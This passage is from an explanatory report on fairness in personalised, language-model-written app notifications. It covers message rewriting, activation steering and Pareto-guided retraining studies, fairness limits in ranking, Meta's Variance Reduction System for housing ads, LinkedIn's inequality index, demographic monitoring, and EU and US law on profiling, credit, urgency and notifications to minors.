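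The edits could also change the meaning. Automatic checks flagged a possible change in about two thirds of the edited pairs, although these checks raise false alarms. One accepted edit changed both the message's intended age group and its recommendation. A delivery app could at least use software to confirm that the price, restaurant and closing time are unchanged.

A live system normally writes only one message to Amina, so to rewrite messages as a pair it would first have to write a second one to an imaginary man. It would then edit one or both, which means several model calls for a single notification. An editor told to preserve the original claims might also keep the stereotype. For example, "Give yourself a night off from cooking" and "You deserve an evening away from the stove" are worded differently, but both assume that Amina cooks.

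It is safer to write the neutral message first and then change only what the customer has asked for, such as language or length. This order also preserved content better in the earlier test of chatbot answers.

### Remove the signal inside the model

A company that runs its own model can also intervene while the model is writing. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Yan and colleagues compared the activations from conversations with and without hints about a group, and averaged the differences to find a direction associated with that group. They then subtracted this direction during generation:

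h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. Setting α = 1 removes the direction exactly, and larger values overshoot.

In Qwen3-8B, with α = 5, removing the race direction cut the share of films associated with the hinted race by 9 to 13 percentage points. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The model's score on a standard knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

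The method often fails to remove one attribute without affecting another. In 18 tests across three models, content associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven, and content associated with the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven. Reducing the effect of age could also remove recommendations that are suitable for a child. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the method as a way to study models rather than as a finished fairness tool. It also requires access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models don't normally give their customers.

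### Retrain the model: the Pareto-guided method

Retraining aims to make the model itself more even-handed, with no extra steps for each message. Islam's Pareto-guided method tries to reduce several disparities at once while preserving how well each message fits its intended audience. A classifier estimates this fit, called personalisation fidelity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment used 240 prompts for messages supporting climate policy and 200 for messages supporting vaccination. Each prompt stated the reader's gender, age band, region and a theme. The method has five steps:

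1. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B, writes one message for each prompt.
2. A model, in most versions the larger Qwen2.5-32B, revises the messages. In some versions it revises a matched pair together, with instructions to make tone, formality, emotion and pressure comparable without stereotyping or patronising either reader.
3. Software rejects revisions that fail set limits. In one version, a message had to contain 45 to 170 words, score at least 0.90 for fidelity and not increase the PBI gap.
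4. From the remaining candidates, software keeps those that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The survivors form the Pareto front, and a weighted score picks the winner.
5. The model trains on the winning messages, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Some versions add direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse messages to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

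Suppose one prompt has four candidates, and only the PBI gap and fidelity matter. The version just described gave a weight of 1.2 to the reduction in the PBI gap and 1.0 to fidelity.

| Candidate | Reduction in PBI gap | Fidelity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.92 | On the front, score 1.28 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.97 | On the front, score 1.09 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | Dominated by B, score 1.01 |
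| D | 0.60 | 0.85 | Rejected for low fidelity |

A becomes the training example. For preference training, the method pairs A with the lowest-scoring candidate that passed the limits, which is C.

### What the retraining changed

Islam trained nine versions of the Qwen model. The table compares three of them with the original and shows the gaps between messages for women and men.

| Version | Climate: formality gap | Climate: PBI gap | Climate: fidelity | Vaccination: formality gap | Vaccination: PBI gap | Vaccination: fidelity |
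|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.071 | 0.833 | 0.954 | 0.035 | 0.844 | 0.959 |
| Messages revised one at a time | 0.024 | 0.747 | 0.925 | 0.017 | 0.822 | 0.913 |
| Pairs revised together, limits on all measures | 0.039 | 0.877 | 0.958 | 0.007 | 0.747 | 0.962 |
| Preference training | 0.007 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.045 | 0.927 | 0.950 |

Preference training nearly eliminated the formality gap in climate messages but widened both the formality and PBI gaps in vaccination messages. Revising pairs together had the opposite effect on the PBI gap, which grew in climate messages and shrank in vaccination messages. Islam concludes that no version is best on every measure and that a company should check several measures before choosing a version.

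Fidelity fell most when the larger model revised each message on its own. That isn't necessarily worse for readers, because a classifier might easily match a message to women because it contains a stereotype.

The PBI results are too noisy to rank the versions. The paper doesn't give its formula for the gap, but the values are several times the directional gaps in Islam's original audit, so they are almost certainly averages of absolute differences, which is how Islam's later paper defines the gap. With one message per prompt, such averages mostly reflect chance variation. By the earlier estimate for GPT-4o, the change between two of them has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.09, which is about the size of both the rise from 0.844 to 0.927 and the fall from 0.833 to 0.747.

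The formality results are somewhat stronger. In climate messages, all nine versions had a smaller gender gap than the original. But Islam compared them all with the same batch of original messages, so an unusually uneven batch would have made every version look better. In vaccination messages, only five of the nine improved. It is unclear why preference training did so well on formality in climate messages, since formality had no weight in the score used to choose its training examples.

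Differences in formality between age bands fell more consistently. The F statistic was lower than the original's for all nine versions on both topics, although the version with preference training barely lowered it for vaccination, from 65.9 to 65.4.

Islam repeated the experiment with seven modified versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B in place of the smaller Qwen model. The gender gap in formality grew in 12 of 14 comparisons with the original Gemma. The PBI gap between women and men fell for all seven versions in climate messages but rose for six of seven in vaccination messages. The method may suit climate messages better, or the original Gemma's gap may have been high by chance in the climate batch and low by chance in the vaccination batch.

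Gemma's training sets were small too. One version learned to write vaccination messages from 46 examples and 14 preference pairs. Islam evaluated both models on the same set of prompts that supplied the training examples, and the paper describes no separate test prompts. The improvements might therefore be smaller on a new theme.

A company would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models, and probably test the model again for each kind of message. It would still have to check which messages the ranking model chose. Islam's prompts all stated gender and age outright, so the results don't show whether a retrained model would treat customers more evenly when its only clue to them was a first name or a year of takeaway orders.

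## How can ranking, delivery and monitoring be made fairer?

Even when the generated text is fair, group differences can arise in which messages the ranking model picks and who receives them. A company can limit these differences and check the results in live use. Meta has done this for housing advertisements, and LinkedIn has measured inequality in product experiments that included notifications.

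### A limit on the gap between groups

Take again the older customers who open the urgent message 5% of the time and the calm one 4%, and the younger customers with the opposite preference. Instead of sending the urgent message ("Last orders at Lantern Kitchen!") to every older customer and no younger one, the company could let the shares who get it differ by at most 20 percentage points. If 60% of customers are older, the ranking model has to solve this problem:

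maximise 0.6 × [5u + 4(1 − u)] + 0.4 × [4v + 5(1 − v)], subject to |u − v| ≤ 0.2

Here u and v are the shares of older and younger customers who get the urgent message, and the sum is the overall open rate in per cent. The sum simplifies to 4.4 + 0.6u − 0.4v, so the best solution is u = 1 and v = 0.8.

| Rule | Older customers who get the urgent message | Younger customers who get it | Overall open rate |
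|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Gap of at most 20 points | 100% | 80% | 4.68% |
| Same gap, and at most 20% urgent in either group | 20% | 0% | 4.52% |

The limit on its own makes things worse for younger customers. Because they are the smaller group, the company loses the fewest opens if it closes the gap by sending most of them a message they like less. A second limit, on the amount of pressure, prevents this.

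Nobody should get the urgent message if the kitchen isn't about to close. Agrawal gives a similar example, "Only 1 left!" when there is plenty of stock, and calls for explicit guardrails. The company can remove such messages before ranking.

A language model could also do the re-ranking. In *LLM-Driven Fairness-Aware Recommender System*, Masum (2026) had two small models choose from a list of software products while considering fairness to customers, products and sellers. Compared with a mathematical optimiser, the models were much fairer to sellers, about as fair to customers and less fair to products. The sizes of these differences depended on the model. Fairness to customers matters most for notifications, so these results give a company little reason to use a language model instead of an explicit limit that it can check.

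### Meta's system for housing ads

Meta limits gaps between groups in ad delivery because of a lawsuit. In June 2022, the US government accused it of using algorithms that discriminated when deciding who saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within days. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The Justice Department later said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

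VRS compares the people who see an ad with everyone the advertiser's targeting allows. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, define the gap, which they call variance, as:

variance = ½ × Σ |share of the ad's views − share of eligible views|

A group's share of eligible views is its share of all the ad views by eligible users in the previous 30 days. Suppose women account for 55% of eligible views but only 40% of an ad's actual views. The variance is half the sum of the gaps for women and men, ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 15%, so 15% of the ad's views would have to move from men to women to match the eligible shares.

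When an ad has reached too few women, VRS can raise its bid in Meta's auction for users whose activity suggests that showing them the ad would narrow the gap. The software that adjusts the bid receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system reaches its goal, the outcome is the same as if it had used those attributes directly.

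The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads with a small variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results in the table, which cover ads with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024.

| Attribute | Variance limit | Target share of ads | Actual share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
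| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, although almost a third of these ads had a variance above 5% for race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, checked the calculations using totals that Meta supplied.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without VRS. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The researchers couldn't see each group's share of the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of their VRS ads instead. If VRS gives every ad a similar audience, variance measured this way will be low almost automatically. The test is therefore better evidence that VRS delivers ads consistently than that it matches the eligible audience.

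Across all 36 pairs of ads, VRS reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12%. In four of six tests of an ad for a hair product, both groups compared saw the ad less. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without helping anyone.

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, apparently with looser limits. When the hair-product ad was labelled as housing, 43% to 44% of the users who saw it were Black. The share was 55% to 60% when the label was employment or credit, and 60% to 65% without VRS. This test used only one ad, repeated three times. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a wider category for financial products replaced credit in January 2025.

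The settlement also counts views instead of people. Imana and colleagues note that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many views it gets. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that Meta could exempt the largest 19% of ads and leave 79% of views outside the limit. A company that limits gaps in its notifications should therefore count the people who receive each offer and give more weight to offers that reach more people.

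Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget equally among four groups defined by race and gender. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. The delivery app could similarly reserve a share of 1,000 discount vouchers for each group, if it knew which group each user belonged to.

### Learning what small groups prefer

PushGen's reward model has an accuracy of 73.58% across all users combined. To check its accuracy for one group, a company can use only that group's clicks to decide which message in each test pair did better, then measure how often the model picks the same message.

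This comparison can show a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose the model picks the truly better message 80% of the time for both groups. The large group's clicks identify that message in 95% of pairs, but the small group's clicks do so in only 70%, because there are fewer of them. The model's measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% for the large group and 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62% for the small one. To remove this effect, the company should measure the model's accuracy for the large group on a random sample no bigger than the small group.

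If the model really is worse for the small group, the company needs more data about that group. A contextual bandit can collect this data if the company sets a minimum exploration rate, the share of notifications whose wording the system picks at random. Algorithms that guarantee such a minimum are one kind of fair bandit.

Suppose a local app has 20,000 customers, 2,000 of whom use it in Bengali, and sends each customer five notifications a week. The app needs about 13,400 notifications to compare two styles with click-through rates of 5% and 4%.

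| Group | Exploration rate | Random notifications per week | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers | 1% | 900 | 15 |
| Bengali speakers | 1% | 100 | 134 |
| Bengali speakers | 10% | 1,000 | 13 |

The real times would be somewhat longer, because the company learns less from repeated messages to the same person than from messages to new people. At a rate of 10%, half of the 1,000 random notifications use the weaker style, which loses about five clicks a week. If the app settled on the wrong style for Bengali speakers, it would lose about 100 clicks a week. But the higher rate exposes Bengali speakers to more experiments, so the company should first remove any message it wouldn't want to send.

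### Caps and user controls

A cap on notifications can't help a group that gets too few. In the earlier example, customers in group B got two notifications a week instead of four because the model's predictions for them were a fifth too low. Raising their cap wouldn't get them more, but dividing their predictions by 0.8 would correct the error, and they would get four.

Lower caps make more sense for groups that need protection. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes an August 2026 court settlement that requires Meta to turn off teenagers' push notifications from 10pm to 7am and, for most of the year, to mute them from 8am to 3pm on weekdays. Together these periods cover 98 of the 168 hours in a week. Security alerts are exempt, as are personal messages during school hours.

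An age-based cap also depends on knowing users' ages. Under the settlement, commercial age checks may mistake up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and those teenagers could still get notifications at night. Meta must treat users as teenagers if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days after they join.

When users can choose their own settings, the system doesn't have to guess their preferences. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off personalised ranking for important ads, such as those for housing and jobs. The delivery app could let Amina choose plain or playful messages and limit how many she gets each week.

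Such settings help only people who find them. The Meta settlement requires some protective settings to be no more than three gestures away and visible without scrolling. Meta must also ask teenagers every 90 days whether they want a feed without personalisation, and it may not preselect an answer. Teenagers can turn these reminders off. The delivery app could ask about tone and volume in the same way. It should then compare how many people in each group change the settings, because a low figure among older customers might mean they can't find the settings.

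### LinkedIn's inequality measure

LinkedIn looks for unequal effects without first choosing which groups to compare. In Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, its researchers describe applying the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income inequality, to thousands of live experiments:

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ mean of x

Here x is one member's result, such as the number of visits, and n is the number of members. The index is 0 when everyone has the same result. The parameter ε sets how strongly it penalises inequality. To choose ε, LinkedIn asks people how many visits they would give up for a more equal distribution.

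Suppose half of an app's customers visit once a month and the other half nine times. With ε = 0.5, the index is 1 − 2² ÷ 5 = 0.20. Two new notification schemes both raise the average from 5 visits to 6.5:

| Scheme | Occasional customers | Frequent customers | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 visit | 9 visits | 0.20 |
| A | 4 visits | 9 visits | 0.04 |
| B | 1 visit | 12 visits | 0.23 |

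An ordinary experiment would rate A and B equally. The index shows that B helps only customers who already visit often.

Each month, LinkedIn's researchers pick the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and meet the teams behind them, who often had not intended those effects. The paper's formula for the significance test leaves out a square root. The correct test divides the difference between two indices by the square root of its variance.

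In LinkedIn's experiments, sending new members one or two notifications in their first week reduced inequality, mainly by helping those most likely to leave. Alerting job seekers within minutes of a suitable job appearing also reduced inequality. Members with weaker professional networks benefited more from these alerts, probably because they were less likely to hear about jobs from people they knew. The size of the benefit is unknown because LinkedIn multiplied the published figures by a random number for confidentiality.

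Batching notifications also reduced inequality, but it did so by affecting mainly the most active members. A lower inequality index can therefore mean that some people use the product less, without others benefiting more.

The index can also miss a change that harms one group. If younger customers gain as many visits as older customers lose, the groups can swap places while the overall spread of visits stays the same. An experiment that includes only people who allow notifications can also mislead, because a change might narrow the differences among them while widening their gap with everyone else. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect on all members.

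### Monitoring without demographic data

A company that doesn't record gender or ethnicity can ask a sample of customers for this information so that it can compare groups directly. It should keep the answers away from the systems that choose messages, and say so in the survey. It should also invite people in several ways, because a survey sent only by notification would miss those who have turned notifications off.

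Another option is to infer users' groups. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, using US census data. Such methods mislabel some people, which usually makes the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. Suppose two groups of equal size have click-through rates of 5% and 3%, and the inferred labels are right 80% of the time in each group. The measured rates are 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 3% = 4.6% and 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.4%, so the measured gap is 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.

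If a survey shows how often the labels are wrong, the measured gap can be corrected. With 80% accuracy, the measured gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one, so a measured gap of 1.2 points means a true gap of 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2 points. This works only if mislabelled people click as often as the rest of the group they actually belong to. A method based on postcodes is most likely to mislabel people who live where few others share their ethnicity, and they may well respond differently from others in their group. Guidehouse found that VRS's results were also sensitive to the minimum probability at which Meta's method assigns a race, which Meta sets at 50%.

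Some people have no label, and leaving them out can bias the results. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency whose Google ads for small-business support went more often to users labelled male. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, but lets advertisers target only the first two. According to research they cite, unknown users are more likely to be poor or non-binary. They divided the budget by gender while still including unknown users, which reduced the imbalance and cost less than more detailed targeting. An audit of notifications should likewise report people without a label as a separate group.

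Buying the missing demographic labels from data brokers is a poor alternative. Corpus and Koenecke cite tests in which brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin flip.

To protect privacy, a company can store only totals for each group and add random noise to them, a technique called differential privacy. One version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe draws the noise from a normal distribution with this standard deviation:

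σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ ÷ ε

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy, and Δ is the most that one record can change the total. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the Atkinson index.) With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and Δ = 1, σ is about 9.7.

For a group with 500 clicks on 10,000 notifications, that noise changes the click-through rate by only about 0.1 points. For a group with 10 clicks on 200 notifications, it is nearly as large as the number of clicks. Waiting longer helps, because the small group would produce about 520 clicks over a year, and a single noisy total would typically be off by 2%. Adding up 52 noisy weekly totals would increase the typical error to about 13%, because each week adds its own noise. These settings protect individual clicks, but hiding everything that one customer did over a year would require much more noise.

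### An audit that joins tests to live results

Tests before release can reveal a difference in wording but not its effect on customers. Live results show the effect but not always the cause. A company can connect the two by labelling each message and keeping the label when it sends the message:

1. Before release, generate matched pairs, run them through the ranking model and label the chosen messages for features such as urgency, price and assumptions about housework.
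2. Give the new system to a random half of the customers in each group, and keep the old one for the other half.
3. For each group, count offers received, opens, completed orders, refunds, complaints and people who turn notifications off. Divide by all customers, including those who get no notifications.
4. Compare the effect of the new system across groups, and use the labels to find which messages are responsible.

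Comparing the change's effect on each group matters because the groups may have differed beforehand. If older customers already opened fewer messages, a lower open rate under the new system doesn't show that the system treats them worse.

Suppose the new system raises opens among older customers from 400 to 500 per 10,000 notifications, but the number who turn notifications off rises from 10 to 40. If the extra 30 people would each have received five notifications a week and opened 4% of them, the company loses six opens a week, which cancels out the 100 extra opens after about 17 weeks. Those 30 people also miss any discount that the app announces only by notification. If the labels show that most of them turned notifications off after an urgent message, the company knows to change its urgent messages.

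Opt-outs are rare, so measuring them takes a lot of data. By the earlier formula, detecting a rise in the opt-out rate from 0.1% to 0.4% requires about 4,300 people per version in each group, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% requires about 23,500. The local app has only 2,000 Bengali speakers, so it would have to combine results from several releases or interview some of those speakers.

Complaints are even rarer, and some groups may complain less for reasons unrelated to the messages. If the complaint form is only in English, for example, few Bengali speakers will use it. Reading every complaint is more useful than comparing totals.

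An outside reviewer should be able to run tests as well as check the company's figures. Guidehouse had no data on costs and ran no test ads, so it could not have found the higher costs that Imana and colleagues measured.

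## Which differences does the law forbid, and which does it require?

No general law in the EU or the United States requires an app to word its notifications the same way for everyone. The law mainly restricts the use of certain data, such as a person's religion, and messages about certain subjects, such as loans. Some rules on children require an app to treat users differently by age. Courts have hardly begun to apply these laws to text from language models, so some answers are uncertain.

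### Sensitive data in EU advertising

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has applied in full since February 2024. It sets two limits on how online platforms, including social networks and marketplaces, may use profiling in advertising. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

- Article 26 bans ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data.
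- Article 28 bans ads that rely on profiling with any personal data when the platform is reasonably certain that the recipient is a minor.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines sensitive data to include ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not gender, age, income or language. A platform can therefore still use a woman's gender to choose her ads.

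According to CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank, the EU's Court of Justice has extended the category of sensitive data to include data from which a sensitive trait can be inferred with sufficient likelihood. An app that prints Amina's first name in a greeting is probably safe, but one that uses the name to guess her religion may not be.

Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers the DSA's ban to apply even when users explicitly consent. A platform therefore couldn't let a restaurant pay to send a Ramadan promotion to users the platform had profiled as Muslim, even if those users would welcome the offer.

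### Is a notification an ad, or an automated decision?

The DSA's limits apply only to advertisements. Content counts as an advertisement only if it promotes somebody's message, the platform presents it on its own interface, and somebody pays the platform specifically to promote it.

Suppose the food-delivery app operates in the EU and sends a notification about Lantern Kitchen's dumplings. The message meets the payment condition if the restaurant paid for the promotion, but probably not if the restaurant pays only its usual commission on orders, because the commission pays for a sale. A reminder that Amina hasn't ordered for nine days promotes the app itself, so nobody has paid for it. Many ordinary notifications are therefore not advertisements under the DSA.

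Even a paid notification might fall outside the DSA's ban. The DSA counts mobile apps as interfaces, but a notification usually appears on the lock screen, which the phone's operating system controls. A court could read the definition of an interface narrowly and exclude lock-screen messages. A broader reading seems more likely, because the narrow one would let platforms avoid the ban by moving their ads out of the app.

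The GDPR's rules on direct marketing don't depend on payment. Anyone can object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, and the company must then stop. Most promotional notifications probably count as direct marketing, including the reminder about nine days without an order.

Article 22 of the GDPR also protects people from decisions that software makes alone, but only when the decision has a legal effect or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Choosing between two messages about dumplings is far too minor to qualify.

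Some targeted notifications might fall under the EU's restrictions on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. In 2018 guidelines, EU privacy regulators accepted that most targeted advertising has no such effect, but made an exception for cases such as repeatedly showing high-interest loans to somebody in financial difficulty. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A lawyer could argue that the same applies to a score used to decide who hears about a loan, at least if the lender offers the loan only by notification.

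### A loan offer worded differently by gender

Suppose a US lending app sends men "Borrow $5,000 at 9%. Apply in two minutes" and women "Money worries? Let's talk through your options." Both groups can get the same loan at the same rate.

This difference is legally riskier than a similar one about dinner, because federal civil-rights law has separate rules for specific fields, such as credit, housing and employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Fair Housing Act, on which the government based its case against Meta, bans any notice or advertisement for a home that indicates a preference based on traits such as race, sex or having children. Employment law has similar rules for job advertisements. A rental notification that read "Ideal for couples without kids" could be illegal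 because of its wording alone.

Food delivery has no equivalent federal rule on gender. The part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers restaurants bans discrimination only by race, colour, religion and national origin. Federal law therefore probably allows the message about a night off from cooking, even if the app sends it only to women.

Whether the loan messages are lawful depends largely on a regulation that, in its long-standing form, bars lenders from making statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a trait such as sex. The women's message leaves out the rate and the invitation to apply, though it doesn't tell anyone to stay away. A federal court in Illinois held in 2023 that the rule doesn't protect people who haven't yet applied, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2024.

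In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed narrowing it to statements suggesting that the lender would refuse somebody or offer worse terms. The proposal would probably allow the softer message. Charging women a higher rate because of their sex would still break the Act itself.

A company might also produce the difference unintentionally, for example by training a ranking model on clicks. Some civil-rights laws allow claims based on unequal results alone, known as disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them under housing and employment laws.

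State law can reach further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for example, applies to nearly all businesses. In 2023, a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue Facebook for allegedly withholding insurance ads from her because of her age and gender. Two years later, a federal appeals court rejected a suit over housing ads that allegedly excluded older people, because the plaintiff hadn't shown that missing the ads harmed her personally. The courts applied different laws, but the contrast matters for notifications because people rarely know which offers they didn't receive.

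In the EU, a 2004 directive bans sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, but exempts the content of advertising. The directive would forbid a lender from offering women a worse loan, but not from describing the same loan to them more gently. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds a duty to tell people when a personalised credit offer comes from automated processing of their data. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

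### A shopping alert with more urgency for older users

Now suppose the delivery app sends older customers "Last orders at Lantern Kitchen!" and younger ones "Lantern Kitchen is open until 11."

If the kitchen won't close for another three hours, the first message is misleading, and the customers' ages hardly matter. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false claims that a product is available only for a very limited time. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive marketing.

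If the kitchen really is about to close, the difference in pressure is harder to challenge. The EU's AI Act has banned some exploitative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban applies when a system does all of the following:

1. exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation
2. materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to
3. causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

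The AI Act's ban could cover a ranking model trained on clicks, because a company can break it by distorting people's behaviour without intending to. But the ban also requires significant harm, and buying an unnecessary dinner doesn't qualify. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give a more serious example, in which AI targets predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in desperate financial need. An urgently worded loan notification might therefore break the Act, even though a similar one about dinner would not.

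The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids unfair practices that are likely to change what people buy, even if they cause no significant harm. If a company could foresee that its practice would sway mainly people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. An older customer could use this rule, but would need evidence that older people are more susceptible to the message. The studies of clicks and donations suggest that such evidence is scarce, though a company's own click data might supply it.

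Privacy law adds little here. Guidelines by the EDPB (2025), the same board of regulators, cover manipulative designs that influence behaviour related to the processing of personal data. "Turn on location now or miss out!" would fall under them more easily than a message that rushes someone into ordering dumplings.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The proposal isn't law, and according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force. The Act would allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

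Article 12 of the proposal would extend the DSA's limits on profiling for ads to businesses that aren't online platforms. Article 13 would ban some harmful personalised prices when a business is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article deals directly with urgent wording, although a separate ban on manipulative interfaces might cover it.

Lawyers read the proposal's definition of vulnerability differently. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not just from belonging to a category. But the text quoted by EU Internet Law & Policy Blog still lists age and disability, and requires other circumstances to be grave enough to impair a person's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but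 an ordinary low income probably wouldn't. According to the blog, the Commission's preferred option had also included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerability, but Article 12 leaves that ban out.

No US federal law specifically bans sending older people more urgent shopping messages than younger people, provided the messages are truthful. Federal age discrimination law covers credit and, for people aged 40 and over, jobs, but it does not cover takeaway food.

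### A 1 a.m. alert to a 15-year-old

For minors, sending everyone the same notification at the same time can itself be the problem. These are the main rules on hours:

| Rule | When covered apps may not notify minors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | Midnight to 6am; also 8am to 3pm on weekdays from September to May | Apparently still blocked by a court |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Midnight to 6am | Due to take effect on 25 January 2027; lawsuit pending |
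| EU, guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA | Core sleep hours, which depend on the minor's age | Guidelines not binding; Article 28 in force |

Both state laws allow these notifications if a parent consents. They also cover only certain apps, mainly social media with personalised feeds. According to Global Dating Insights' *New York Finalizes Act to Restrict Addictive Social Feeds for Minors*, New York's rules apply to platforms where monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds. A food-delivery app would almost certainly fall outside both laws, so it could send a 15-year-old a notification at 1 a.m. even if both were in force.

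For now, a social media app can probably also send a teenager in California a notification at night. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the state's law before it took effect. *Federal Court Partially Blocks California Law Tackling Minors' Social Media Addiction*, from California Insider, reports that Judge Edward Davila blocked the limits on notifications on 31 December 2024 but let most of the law stand. He accepted that the state wanted to protect sleep and schoolwork, but found the law too selective because it would have stopped Facebook from sending a teenager a team's result at night while still allowing a sports site to send it.

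Judge Davila tested the notification limits under strict scrutiny, the hardest standard for a law that restricts speech, but applied an easier one to the rules on feeds and default settings, according to a summary of *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In September 2025 an appeals court largely upheld his refusal to block those rules, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*. Because that appeal concerned the rules Davila had not blocked, his order against the notification limits appears to remain in place.

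In March 2026, the same appeals court also left parts of a separate California law on children's data blocked. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), it found the law's limits on data use and manipulative design were probably too vague. A future law on the wording of notifications to children could face the same objection, whereas a ban on sending them between midnight and 6am is at least clear.

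New York published its final rules on 28 July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. NetChoice sued there as well in November, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*. The trade group argues that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and it has asked a federal judge to block the rules before January. The California decision helps its case on notifications but doesn't bind a court in New York.

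Elsewhere in the United States, Meta's settlement already keeps teenagers' push notifications off at night, but it binds only Meta.

Under Article 28 of the EU's DSA, platforms that minors can use must protect those minors' privacy, safety and security. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the smallest companies are exempt. The duty could apply to a large delivery marketplace as well as a social network. The European Commission (2025) recommends in its guidelines that platforms turn off minors' push notifications by default and keep them off during core sleep hours, even for minors who have turned them on.

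The guidelines also say that notifications minors have turned on should concern only their contacts and the accounts they follow or engage with, and should name the person or creator they come from. "Everyone's talking about this!" would fail, even if a reward model predicted that it would get many clicks. If a restaurant had paid for a notification, the DSA's ban on profiling minors for ads could make it unlawful at any hour.

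Companies can't safely ignore the guidelines, even though they aren't binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, and it criticised push notifications among other features. The investigation was still under way when the Commission described the finding in a later document (European Commission, 2026).

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a binding rule, the EU KIDS Act, which would regulate notifications along with other design features. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* explains that the Act would generally set 15 as the minimum age for opening one's own social media account, and that it would cover social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and chatbots. Delivery apps aren't on that list.
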